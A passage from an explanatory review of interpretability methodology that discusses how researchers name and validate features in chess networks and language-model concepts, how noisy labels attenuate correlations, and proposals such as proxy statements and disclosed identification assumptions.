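Even the strongest player was a weaker judge of chess than the network, which won all five of their games without search. The researchers show a position where only a knight sacrifice preserves White's advantage, and say that such a player might miss it. The player could then mark a feature as inconsistent because they don't recognize the idea behind it.

### High precision, low recall

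The researchers also tested their names for features against written rules. They counted a feature as active on a square if it exceeded a tenth of its maximum. Precision and recall mean the same as in Karvonen and colleagues' study, but here they apply to squares instead of whole positions. Some of the results were:

| Name of the feature | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Opponent's knight | 100% | 100% |
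| Squares an opponent's rook defends along its row | 99.3% | 23.8% |
| Opponent's queen threatens checkmate | 67.0% | 10.0% |
| Check that costs a rook or queen | 71.5% | 11.6% |
| Own queen or rook can give checkmate | 64.5% | 75.2% |

A precision of 100 per cent shows only that every square where the feature is active belongs to the named set. Even the name "a square on the chessboard" would have perfect precision, so we need recall to tell whether a name is too broad. The second feature in the table is inactive on about three quarters of the squares that satisfy its rule, so the evidence supports a narrower name, something like "certain squares that a rook defends". It would take further tests to find out which squares.

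The difference matters for one of the researchers' main examples. White can give checkmate by capturing a pawn on h7 with the queen, because a black knight on g7 blocks the rook on f7 from defending the pawn. The rook feature is active on g7 but not on h7, and the researchers take this as a signal that the rook does not defend the pawn. But a feature with a recall of 23.8 per cent is usually inactive on defended squares too, so its inactivity on h7 is weak evidence for that reading. Their intervention is better evidence, because copying the feature's activity from g7 to h7 cut the probability of the checkmating move from 28.8 to 9.3 per cent. The printed rule for this feature also refers to an opponent's knight, which may be a misprint or may point to the narrower pattern.

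The researchers attribute low recall to *feature splitting*, in which a network divides one concept among several more specific features. If so, the broad name may fit the group as a whole, but it would still be too broad for any single feature. They could check whether it fits the group by seeing whether other features are active on the squares that one feature misses.

They describe the precision as consistently high, but it is between 64.5 and 74 per cent for four of the six tactical features. They point out that their test is strict, since it counts weak activity on an irrelevant square as an error. However, the test is too lenient for the last feature in the table, which is named after checkmate but whose rule only requires check. Every checkmate is a check, so precision for checkmate can be no higher than 64.5 per cent and is probably lower.

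### Defining envy and democracy

Concepts outside chess rarely come with rules that a program can apply. In *What are They Thinking?*, Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues (2026) set out a procedure for defining such a concept before training a probe on it, and tried it on ambition, investigation, democracy and envy. They drafted a definition and asked a language model for examples without showing it the draft. Each researcher independently labelled the examples, using both the definition and intuition. They then revised the definition, adding anything they had relied on that it omitted and removing anything that proved unimportant.

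After two or three rounds, they had these definitions (shortened here):

- **Ambition:** a desire to achieve a goal, a result or higher status through effort, skill or courage.
- **Investigation:** a systematic inquiry to uncover facts or solve a problem.
- **Democracy:** a system of government in which the people hold power, with equal rights, the rule of law and accountable leaders.
- **Envy:** resentment or discontent at an advantage that somebody else seems to have and that one lacks and wants.

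Next, the researchers had to prevent a probe from succeeding by detecting telltale patterns, such as the word "envious" or a difference in style. They took 30,000 short passages from old books as templates. For each template they used, GPT-4o wrote one text with the concept and one without it, both imitating the template's structure. In one pair for ambition, one text describes a man who aims "to reach a million followers this year" and the other describes a woman who needs her followers to see something. The researchers then searched for word stems such as "ambit" and "aspir" and removed any pair that named the concept or a close synonym.

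Some words that give a concept away are also part of its meaning. For democracy, the researchers told GPT-4o to minimise words such as "vote" and "representative". In one resulting example, a woman suggests that an online community could decide something, which is very different from a system of government with the rule of law. Removing the obvious words makes the probe's task harder, but it may also exclude some of the clearest cases of democracy.

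These precautions also left many clues in the vocabulary. Abdelwahab and colleagues averaged the vectors that a language model uses to represent individual words before it processes them in context. A probe on these averages identified ambition with 87 per cent accuracy, against 50 per cent for guessing. Probes on the model's later layers reached a little over 90 per cent. The researchers conclude that simple averaging is enough to detect a concept in a short text, but this also means that word choice alone is enough to predict most of the labels. They acknowledge that subtle patterns may remain.

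### Checking the machine's labels by hand

GPT-4o also relabelled every example, and the researchers compared its labels with human ones:

| Concept | Annotators | Examples labelled | Examples used for the check | GPT-4o's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambition | 4 | 397 | 360 | 98% |
| Envy | 4 | 500 | 471 | 93% |
| Investigation | 1 | 500 | 500 | 92% |
| Democracy | 1 | 600 | 600 | 92% |

For ambition and envy, the annotators' agreement was 0.75 on Fleiss' kappa, a version of Cohen's kappa for more than two people. This is good agreement, and it shows that people can apply the written definition consistently. But the annotators were following that definition, and some belonged to the group that wrote it, so strangers asked what "envy" means might still define it differently.

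The accuracy figures are probably somewhat too high. Before the check, the researchers removed examples that the annotators disagreed on or were unsure about, which are likely to be the hardest. If GPT-4o did no better than guessing on those, its accuracy on all the examples would be about 93.5 per cent for ambition and 90.5 per cent for envy. The researchers also revised GPT-4o's instructions until it exceeded 90 per cent on the hand-labelled examples, so the figures partly reflect tuning to those examples.

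Only one person annotated investigation and democracy, so we don't know how often a second annotator would have agreed. Abdelwahab and colleagues note that the annotators were students and that some examples were quite subjective. In one example of envy, the speaker wants to wear another man's Olympic medal while the crowd cheers, but readers could disagree about whether the speaker feels any resentment or discontent.

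Errors in the labels also limit what a probe's accuracy can show. If 92 per cent of the democracy labels are right, a probe that detects democracy perfectly will score about 92 per cent. A probe that scores 97 per cent must have learned some of GPT-4o's mistakes.

### Recognising a concept from its words

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, built a library of 33,732 concepts to train a language model whose predictions pass through named concepts. Another language model named the concepts from groups of similar tags. A language model can produce a fluent name for almost any group of tags, even one in which people would see no concept, so the researchers tested whether people could recognise the concepts without a definition.

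For each concept, they listed the words that were unusually common in passages with that concept. They ranked each word *w* for concept *c* by

lift(w, c) = P(w | c) / P(w)

For example, if "gambit" is 200 times as common in passages about chess openings as in the whole collection, its lift is 200.

Nine people saw only these lists, for a sample of 100 concepts. They named each list and rated from 1 to 5 whether its words formed a recognisable concept. Of 303 responses, 55 per cent rated the list 4 or 5, 27 per cent rated it 3, and 17 per cent rated it 1 or 2. So people could often find a concept in the words, but the study does not report how often the names they wrote meant the same as the machine's.

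Instead, in a second stage, eight people rated how well different names fitted the lists for 34 of the concepts. They did not know where the names came from, and nobody rated a name they had written:

| Source of the name | Average fit (1 to 5) |
|---|---|
| The language model | 3.98 |
| Another person | 3.50 |
| A concept with a similar name | 2.72 |
| A neighbouring concept in the library's subject classification | 2.08 |
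| A deliberately vague filler | 1.62 |

The names borrowed from other concepts scored much lower, even though they also came from the library and were presumably just as fluent, so fluency alone was not enough for a high rating. Fluency could still explain some of the language model's half-point lead over people, and so could the model having seen the original tags when the people had not. The lead was smaller for the least coherent lists (0.22 points, compared with more than 0.5 for the others), which suggests that the model's names depend on real structure in the words.

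The results support the library's names for its concepts, at least on average. They do not show that a passage labelled with a concept expresses it, because the raters saw lists of words, not the passages. Madsen and colleagues also say the study does not validate each concept individually.

### Language models as judges

People cannot read millions of passages, so Madsen and colleagues used a language model to rate how well concepts fitted the passages. It rated 12.2 million pairs of a concept and a passage from the data used to build the library. The ratings averaged 3.50 out of 5, and 98 per cent were at least 2, but a 2 means only "Weakly present/tangentially related". When a trained program assigned concepts to new passages, the average rating was 2.94, just below the level for "moderately present". Three people also rated a sample of 50 passages.

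Mistral-Small-3.1-24B named the concepts and also served as the judge. If it misinterprets a technical term, it may give a concept the wrong name and then approve that name wherever it appears. A judge from another developer would be less likely to repeat the mistake, but two judges can disagree, as Klein's did over the edited reviews.

Madsen and colleagues argue that their human study supports using a language model to rate names on a large scale. The study is more direct evidence for the names than for the model as a judge. They could test the model by giving it the same lists and candidate names and comparing its ratings with people's, especially on the lists people found difficult. Chess may be even harder for such judges. The researchers who studied Leela reported in April 2026 that language models struggled to interpret its features reliably, even when given the board and the active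 squares.

### How noisy labels weaken a correlation

Random disagreement between annotators makes a network's relation to a concept look weaker than it is. Calculating the size of this effect requires knowing each measure's reliability. *Post-transcriptional regulation across human tissues* (2015), a biology paper, defines reliability as the share of the variation in a measurement that comes from real differences rather than noise. If two independent measurements are equally reliable, the correlation between them estimates that share.

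The psychologist Charles Spearman published the formula in 1904. Moss (2019), in *Correcting for attenuation due to measurement error*, uses it to recover the true correlation from the observed one. Written the other way round, it is

observed correlation = true correlation × √(R₁ × R₂)

where R₁ and R₂ are the reliabilities of the two measures. Suppose that a component's activity has a true correlation of 0.9 with how forcing moves are. If the labels have a reliability of 0.64 and there is no noise in the activity score, a researcher will observe

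0.9 × √(0.64 × 1) = 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72

Squaring the observed correlation suggests that the component accounts for 52 per cent of the variation in how forcing moves are, but the true figure is 81 per cent. Even a perfect component would have a correlation of only 0.8 with these labels. In the biology paper, the estimated reliabilities were 0.21 for protein levels and 0.77 for the corresponding RNA, so the highest correlation one could expect to observe was about 0.40.

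Averaging the ratings of several people reduces the noise. In Madsen and colleagues' first stage, the reliability of one person's coherence rating was 0.43. For the average of *k* people, the standard formula is

R_k = kR / (1 + (k − 1)R)

which gives 0.69 for three people and 0.87 for nine. The highest correlation one could expect with a noise-free score rises from 0.66 for one person to 0.83 for three and 0.93 for nine. Readers cannot make this calculation for the players' ratings of Leela's features without a measure of their agreement.

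Correcting for noise can also go wrong. *Measured or Real?* (2026) lists the assumptions behind the correction, including that errors average to zero for every item and are independent between the two measures. The correction can also produce impossible results when a reliability is close to zero. For two scores that researchers use to describe training images, the corrected correlation was above 1 in 70 of 100 image classes. The errors in the two scores were also correlated (0.28) when both came from the same training run, so the paper recommends correlating scores from different runs.

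Errors might easily be shared in a study of Maia-3, which imitates human players. If players overlook a quiet threat, they may label the move "not forcing", and Maia-3 may overlook the threat too. Suppose that the labels and the component's activity both have a reliability of 0.64 and that their errors correlate at 0.5. With a true correlation of 0.9, the observed correlation is

0.9 × 0.64 + 0.5 × 0.36 = 0.756

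Dividing by 0.64, as if the errors were independent, gives an impossible "true" correlation of 1.18. Even if the component had no relation to forcing moves, the shared errors would produce a correlation of 0.18.

The formula also cannot correct a shared mistake, because it estimates the result we would get with the average answer of a very large panel. If most players miss a certain kind of threat, a larger panel will only measure that omission more precisely.

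### Concepts that people lack

All these checks treat human usage as the standard, but a network that plays a game better than any person may use concepts that nobody has named. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, the published version of *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for such concepts. They argue that interpretability research has focused on knowledge that people and machines share and has tried to force the rest into human terms.

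They define a concept as a unit of knowledge and represent it as a list of weights *v* on AlphaZero's activations. To find one, they compare the line of play that AlphaZero's search prefers with a worse line that it also considered. They then look for a *v* with small, mostly zero weights that satisfies

v·z⁺ₜ ≥ v·z⁻ₜ

at each step *t*, where z⁺ₜ and z⁻ₜ are the activations in the better and worse lines. This requires no human labels.

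The researchers kept a concept only if a second program improved at positions involving it after studying examples, and if the concept contained information found in AlphaZero's games but not in human ones. They then showed positions based on these concepts to four leading grandmasters. In one position, most players would capture a pawn on h5 with a rook to attack the king, but AlphaZero retreats its queen to c1 and regroups on the other side of the board. After studying AlphaZero's moves in some of the positions, the grandmasters were better at finding its moves in others.

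The grandmasters' improvement is good evidence that the positions had something in common that experts could learn, even though the method started without a name for it. It is weaker evidence that they learned the particular concept *v* represents. There were only four grandmasters, and they may have just become used to AlphaZero's style, which comparing their scores before and after studying cannot rule out. Their improvement also does not show that AlphaZero uses *v* to choose its moves. The researchers fitted *v* to separate good lines from bad ones, so the fit alone shows only that *v* is associated with that difference.

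The claim that people lack these concepts also depends on a proxy. To decide where to look, Schut and colleagues compared how many independent directions AlphaZero's activations covered in its own games and in grandmasters' games. They informally call this number a proxy for the number of concepts. But a pattern may be missing from grandmasters' games because grandmasters know it and consider it bad. Schut and colleagues say that the new concepts often combine familiar ideas in ways that break with traditional principles.

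They also found it hard to label the concepts without oversimplifying them. Their rough description of the queen retreat is "dynamic piece maneuvers that span the chess board". That description would not help a player find the move, and the grandmasters learned from examples instead.

A low rating from chess players can therefore mean either that a feature follows no pattern or that it follows one they don't know. Without a further test, a researcher could defend any badly named feature by saying that the network has its own concepts. Schut and colleagues' approach suggests a test in which players see some of the squares where a feature is active and then predict its activity on new boards. If their predictions improve, the feature follows a pattern that people can learn. But if players have to learn the pattern from examples, it is probably not what they already meant by "forcing", and the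 feature needs a different name.

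## How to report the gap between a proxy and its concept

A reader who finds "this head detects forcing moves" in an abstract cannot tell which rule labeled moves as forcing, or how the head behaves on moves where the rule and the concept disagree. A paper can fix much of this by claiming no more than its experiments support and by describing the labeling rule in enough detail for readers to judge it.

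### Four claims and the evidence for each

The sentence about the head can express at least four claims. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* grades the evidence for several kinds of claim about sparse features as weak, moderate or stronger, and most of its criteria also suit attention heads and probes. The table adapts them:

| Claim | Evidence it needs | Evidence that is too weak |
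|---|---|---|
| **Decodability:** a probe can predict the label from the activations | Accuracy on unseen inputs, compared with a relevant baseline | A correlation in the training data |
| **Specificity:** the score follows the label and not certain named nuisances | Negative examples that closely resemble positive ones, and edits that change only a nuisance | High accuracy on ordinary test data |
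| **Effect:** the component affects behaviour on labelled inputs | A targeted intervention with the predicted result, compared with edits of similar size elsewhere | A change in behaviour without controls |
| **Concept:** the component handles the concept | Evidence of specificity and effect, tests of other routes through the network, and evidence that the label measures the concept | A successful ablation and a plausible name |

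The survey's criteria do not require that the label measure the concept, so that requirement is an addition. The criteria apply to one claim in one setting, not to a whole paper.

The claims become more ambitious from top to bottom, but a study doesn't have to establish them in order. Litman, for example, measured effects without training a probe.

Even a well-controlled effect can mislead about how a network normally works. The survey illustrates this with a network that has three activations, following an argument that Makelov and colleagues published in 2024. The output is the sum of the last two:

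output = a₂ + a₃

Input A produces the activations (2, 0, 1), so its output is 1. Input B produces (0, 0, 0), so its output is 0. The activation a₁ differs between the inputs, but nothing later in the network uses it. A researcher copies the part of A's activations that lies along the direction (1, 1, 0) into B. B's activations become (1, 1, 0), and its output rises to 1, the same as A's.

a₃, which normally makes the outputs differ, is still 0, even though the researcher seems to have found the direction that carries the answer. The patch took a difference from an activation that the network doesn't use and wrote it into one that is normally idle on these inputs. Copying the activations one at a time would reveal the mistake, because only a₃ changes the output by itself.

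Ablation can miss a component that the network normally relies on. If a second component can do the same job, removing the first may change nothing.

### A short proxy statement

Authors could describe their label in a half-page statement. It would give the intended sense of the concept, the exact labeling rule, its known errors, its agreement with an alternative rule, the nuisance variables tested and untested, the population sampled, and any use of the network's own output.

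The example below uses a rule that counts the opponent's good replies, which avoids the gap rule's error on mate threats with two defences. The settings are illustrative, and daggers (†) mark invented figures.

| Item | Statement |
|---|---|
| Intended sense | A move that leaves the opponent at most two replies that avoid serious loss, whether or not a human player could see why. Long-term pressure does not count. |
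| Rule and settings | Stockfish 18 scores every legal reply at depth 20, using one processor thread and clearing its memory between positions. A move is forcing if at most two replies score within 200 centipawns of the best. Any forced mate counts as 10,000 centipawns. The data exclude checkmates and stalemates. |
| Known misses | Checks with three or more equally good replies, including some knight forks of king and queen. The rule misses about 25 per cent† of the moves that players call forcing. |
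| Known false alarms | Blunders that only one or two replies can exploit. Players reject 18 per cent† of the moves that the rule marks. |
| Agreement with a rival | The rule "check, capture or threat" gives the same label to 79 per cent† of 1,000 moves (kappa 0.48†). |
| Nuisances tested | Whether the move gives check, whether it captures, and which piece moves |
| Nuisances not tested | The strength of the move and its distance from the enemy king |
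| Population | 20,000† moves from rated Lichess games between players rated 1800 to 2200, one per game, after move 10. Forcing moves that the players overlooked are missing. |
| Use of the network's output | None for the labels or the sample. Each comparison move is the unmarked move that Maia-3 ranks highest in the same position. |

The entry on misses may surprise readers because it includes some forks. A knight that forks king and queen may leave the king three squares to go to, but the opponent loses the queen whichever one they choose. The three replies therefore score about the same, and the rule labels the fork "not forcing". A researcher who used this label to study Litman's head would want to know that it misses such forks.

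Estimating the errors requires checking unmarked moves as well as marked ones. Suppose that three players judge 100 moves of each kind and the majority decides. They reject 18 of the marked moves and call 9 of the unmarked moves forcing. The rule marks 250 of every 1,000 moves, so

correctly marked = 250 × 0.82 = 205

missed = 750 × 0.09 ≈ 68

share missed = 68 / (205 + 68) ≈ 25 per cent

Unmarked moves are so common that an error rate of 9 per cent among them means the rule misses a quarter of all forcing moves. This estimate is rough. The sample contains only nine missed moves, so the true share could easily be 15 or 35 per cent.

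Litman's September 2026 paper contains several of these items. It defines a fork in code and explains why it leaves some forks out. A king can rarely fork safely, and a queen that forks the other queen usually gets exchanged for it. The paper also states how it picks comparison moves. The quiet move is the one Maia-3 scores highest among the moves that meet the definition of quiet, and the best alternative is the non-fork to which Maia-3 gives the highest probability.

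The fork results are relative to the best alternative, so Maia-3's ranking affects them even though it isn't used to label forks. Repeating the analysis with alternatives chosen by Stockfish would show whether this matters.

### Rewriting one sentence

With such a statement in the paper, the authors can refer to "the two-reply label" and state their result precisely. Each version below assumes that they have the evidence for it:

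| Claim | "This head detects forcing moves" becomes |
|---|---|
| Decodability | "A linear probe on this head's output predicts the two-reply label with 84 per cent† accuracy on balanced, unseen data. A probe on the board input reaches 71 per cent†." |
| Specificity | "The probe's score falls when an edit gives the opponent more good replies, and barely changes when an edit only adds or removes a check. We did not test the strength of the move." |
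| Effect | "Removing this head lowers the scores of moves with the two-reply label by 0.47† logits more than the scores of other moves." |
| Concept | "This head promotes forcing moves by every type of piece, under each definition we tested, and the effect does not come from checks, captures or the strength of the move." |

Only the last version resembles the original sentence, and it would take several experiments to justify. The published results for Litman's head support a version of the effect claim that covers only safe, non-capturing knight forks of king and queen, in the smallest model, when it imitates strong players.

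Small words matter too. The "the" in "the forcing-move head" implies that no other head does the job, which removing one head cannot show. Joshi and colleagues also recommend stating the *estimand*, the exact quantity that a study sets out to measure. For the effect claim above it is

average Δ over moves with the label − average Δ over moves without it

where Δ is the change in a move's score when the head is removed. Writing this down makes it obvious that the result depends on the label and on the choice of comparison moves.

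### Several definitions, and when to use a narrower name

If a concept has several reasonable definitions, researchers should list them before seeing the results and report the result for each, along with the effect of changing thresholds and engine depth. This prevents them from choosing the definition that gives the largest effect, although agreement between definitions can still be misleading.

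Suppose that only the effect claim has support so far. In the 1,000 moves from the proxy statement, 150 give check, and 100 of these have the two-reply label. Removing the head lowers the score of every checking move by 1.4 logits and leaves all the others unchanged. Three rules would then give these results, all invented:

| Rule | Moves marked | Average Δ, marked | Average Δ, unmarked | Difference |
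|---|---|---|---|---|
| At most two good replies | 250 | −0.56 | −0.09 | −0.47 |
| Check, capture or threat | 300 | −0.70 | 0.00 | −0.70 |
| Check | 150 | −1.40 | 0.00 | −1.40 |

All three differences are negative, but only because each definition marks many checks. Of the 250 moves with the two-reply label, 150 do not give check, and removing the head has no effect on any of them. The results therefore don't support the claim that the head promotes forcing moves "however one defines them". A report should also give the results separately for the moves on which the definitions disagree. Averaging the three differences into one figure of −0.86 would hide the dependence on checks, and the average would change if somebody added another check-based definition.

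Here the head's name should refer to checks rather than forcing moves. If the effect also disappeared when other pieces gave check, "check-giving knight move" would be even better. Researchers could instead keep the name "forcing-move head" and add a caveat that it responds mainly to checks by knights, but the name is likely to appear in titles, figures and other people's summaries, where few readers will see the caveat. A narrower name is better when researchers can describe in ordinary words which cases produce the effect and have found no effect in other cases.

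*Chessformer* shows how specific such names can be. It describes one feature of Maia-3 as an enemy knight that the player's bishop attacks and an enemy bishop defends, and another as an enemy knight pinned by the player's bishop. Both descriptions are narrower than "threat detector". However, they are based on the squares that activate each feature most strongly. The survey of sparse autoencoders classes a label supported only by selected examples as weakly supported, so narrow names need testing as much as broad ones.

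A caveat is better than a narrower name when the boundary is unknown. If a researcher has tested only knights, putting "knight" in the head's name would suggest, without evidence, that the head doesn't respond to bishops. A more accurate description is "moves that give check (tested only for knights)".

### Lessons from language-model benchmarks

The largest study of how researchers justify such names is *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), in which 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Of the papers reviewed, 78.2 per cent defined what they were measuring, but 47.8 per cent of those definitions were contested. Only 53.4 per cent of the papers offered evidence of construct validity, and 16.0 per cent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. When a second person reviewed 46 of the papers, agreement was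 moderate (0.524 on a scale similar to kappa), so the exact percentages are less certain than the general pattern.

The study makes eight recommendations: define the phenomenon, measure only that phenomenon, sample representative items, acknowledge the limits of reused data, prepare for test items leaking into training data, use statistics, analyse errors and justify the measure's validity. Most of them carry over to interpretability. "Define the phenomenon" includes listing what the definition leaves out and measuring its components separately. For forcing moves, that would mean reporting separate results for checks, captures and quiet threats. The advice on reused data applies to every study that uses Stockfish 8's scores. When analysing errors, researchers should check whether the failures correlate with something other than the intended concept, as McGrath and colleagues did when they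 found that their probe's worst errors involved queens about to be captured.

Leakage applies less directly to interpretability. A language model that has seen the test questions may score higher without having the ability being tested, whereas a chess network that saw a position in training still computes something when it sees the position again. The more relevant leakage here is from the network's output into the labels, and the recommendations do not cover it.

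Bean and colleagues apply their advice to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They judge it a generally valid measure of how well models solve such problems, but ask for more clarity when people interpret it as a measure of "logical reasoning". This is the same choice between a narrow name and a broad one. They also recommend comparing a new benchmark with existing ones for similar phenomena, which 35.2 per cent of the papers did. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) develops this idea by adapting convergent and discriminant validity to 56 benchmarks.

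### Proposals for interpretability papers

In a May 2026 position paper, *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, Lin and Liu ask authors to state their *identification assumptions*, the conditions under which an experiment's result would establish a causal claim. Authors would declare in the abstract whether they make a causal claim and name the strategy that supports it. They would also number their assumptions, explain how to test each one or what would count against it, and discuss what happens to the conclusions if an assumption fails.

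Their example is a well-known study of how GPT-2 works out who receives something in a sentence. Among other assumptions, the study would have had to state that the attention heads it found include every route to the answer, and that patching does not activate routes the model doesn't normally use. The three-activation example above violates the second assumption.

Lin and Liu audited ten papers. None had a section on identification assumptions, though six discussed some of them. Five treated a validation score, such as how well a circuit reproduces the model's behaviour, as if it established the causal claim, and three more did so in part. Lin and Liu chose the papers deliberately rather than at random, and only one person coded them, so the audit shows that the problem exists but not how common it is.

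In Lin and Liu's follow-up, two coders saw only the titles, abstracts and publication details of 30 further papers. An abstract cannot show whether a paper has a section on assumptions, so their finding that none of the papers had one was almost certain in advance. The coders also agreed poorly on whether papers disclosed their assumptions (kappa 0.26). Lin and Liu take this as a sign that papers disclose them unclearly, but it could equally mean that the coding rule was unclear.

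In *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) propose a public platform where researchers could post replications, criticisms and negative results at any time and gradually turn them into guidelines. They motivate the proposal with two peer-reviewed studies that reached contradictory conclusions about the same mechanism. A third study found that both were partly right but that their methods made the two studies impossible to compare.

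Lan and colleagues suggest that their platform record which claims depend on which assumptions and warn readers when an assumption turns out to be false. This would be especially useful for labels. If somebody showed that Stockfish's "threats" score omits checkmate, the platform would warn readers of every study that had used the score. The platform has no users yet. Lan and colleagues support the idea with precedents from other fields, such as a reporting standard in genetics, but do not measure whether those standards improved research.

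Both proposals are mainly about whether an experiment supports a claim about the network. Lin and Liu's list of assumptions for probing omits the assumption that the labels measure the concept they are named after. Bean and colleagues focus on that question but do not look inside the model. An interpretability paper needs to report on both questions, and a proxy statement would cover the second, which the interpretability proposals mostly leave out.

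### Effort and empty compliance

Checklists take time, and authors can complete them without doing the work they are meant to encourage. *Understanding AI from the Inside* admits that its framework for evaluating interpretability methods could require too many resources for large studies. The framework's human evaluations are slow and subjective, and its thresholds for success may have little theoretical basis.

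Some items take more work than others. Researchers must already have chosen a rule, engine settings and a sample, so writing them down takes minutes. Comparing the labels with a second rule takes some programming. In the example's human check, three players each judge 200 moves, which would take five hours in total at half a minute per move. Nuisance edits and ablations on new kinds of move take more work, but a paper that makes only a decodability claim does not need an ablation. The survey of sparse autoencoders similarly advises choosing controls to suit the claim instead of applying every test to every study. Bean and colleagues do not expect every benchmark to satisfy every item, but they ask authors to explain why they skipped any.

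Empty compliance is harder to prevent. Lin and Liu want reviewers to distinguish real assumptions and tests from boilerplate. Lan and colleagues would keep guidelines to a minimum, let the community remove arbitrary ones, and treat them as only one part of judging a study, because passing a checklist can give a false sense of rigour. These proposals are sensible but depend on reviewers having the time and knowledge to look closely. Lin and Liu also exempt papers that avoid causal language, so an author could replace "represents" with "is associated with" in the abstract and change nothing else.

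A proxy statement is somewhat harder to fake if the authors release the labels, because anyone can then recalculate the agreement with a rival rule or inspect the moves on which the two rules disagree. Readers can't check a claim like "We considered alternative definitions" this way. Even if they release the labels, authors could pick a rival they knew would agree with their rule, or list only nuisances they knew would cause no trouble.

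None of these proposals comes with evidence that disclosure makes claims more accurate. One could test a proxy statement by giving two groups of chess players the same paper, but including the statement in only one group's copy. Both groups would then predict how the head responds to new moves, such as a harmless check or a quiet mate threat. If readers learn what the label means from the statement, the group that has it should predict more accurately.
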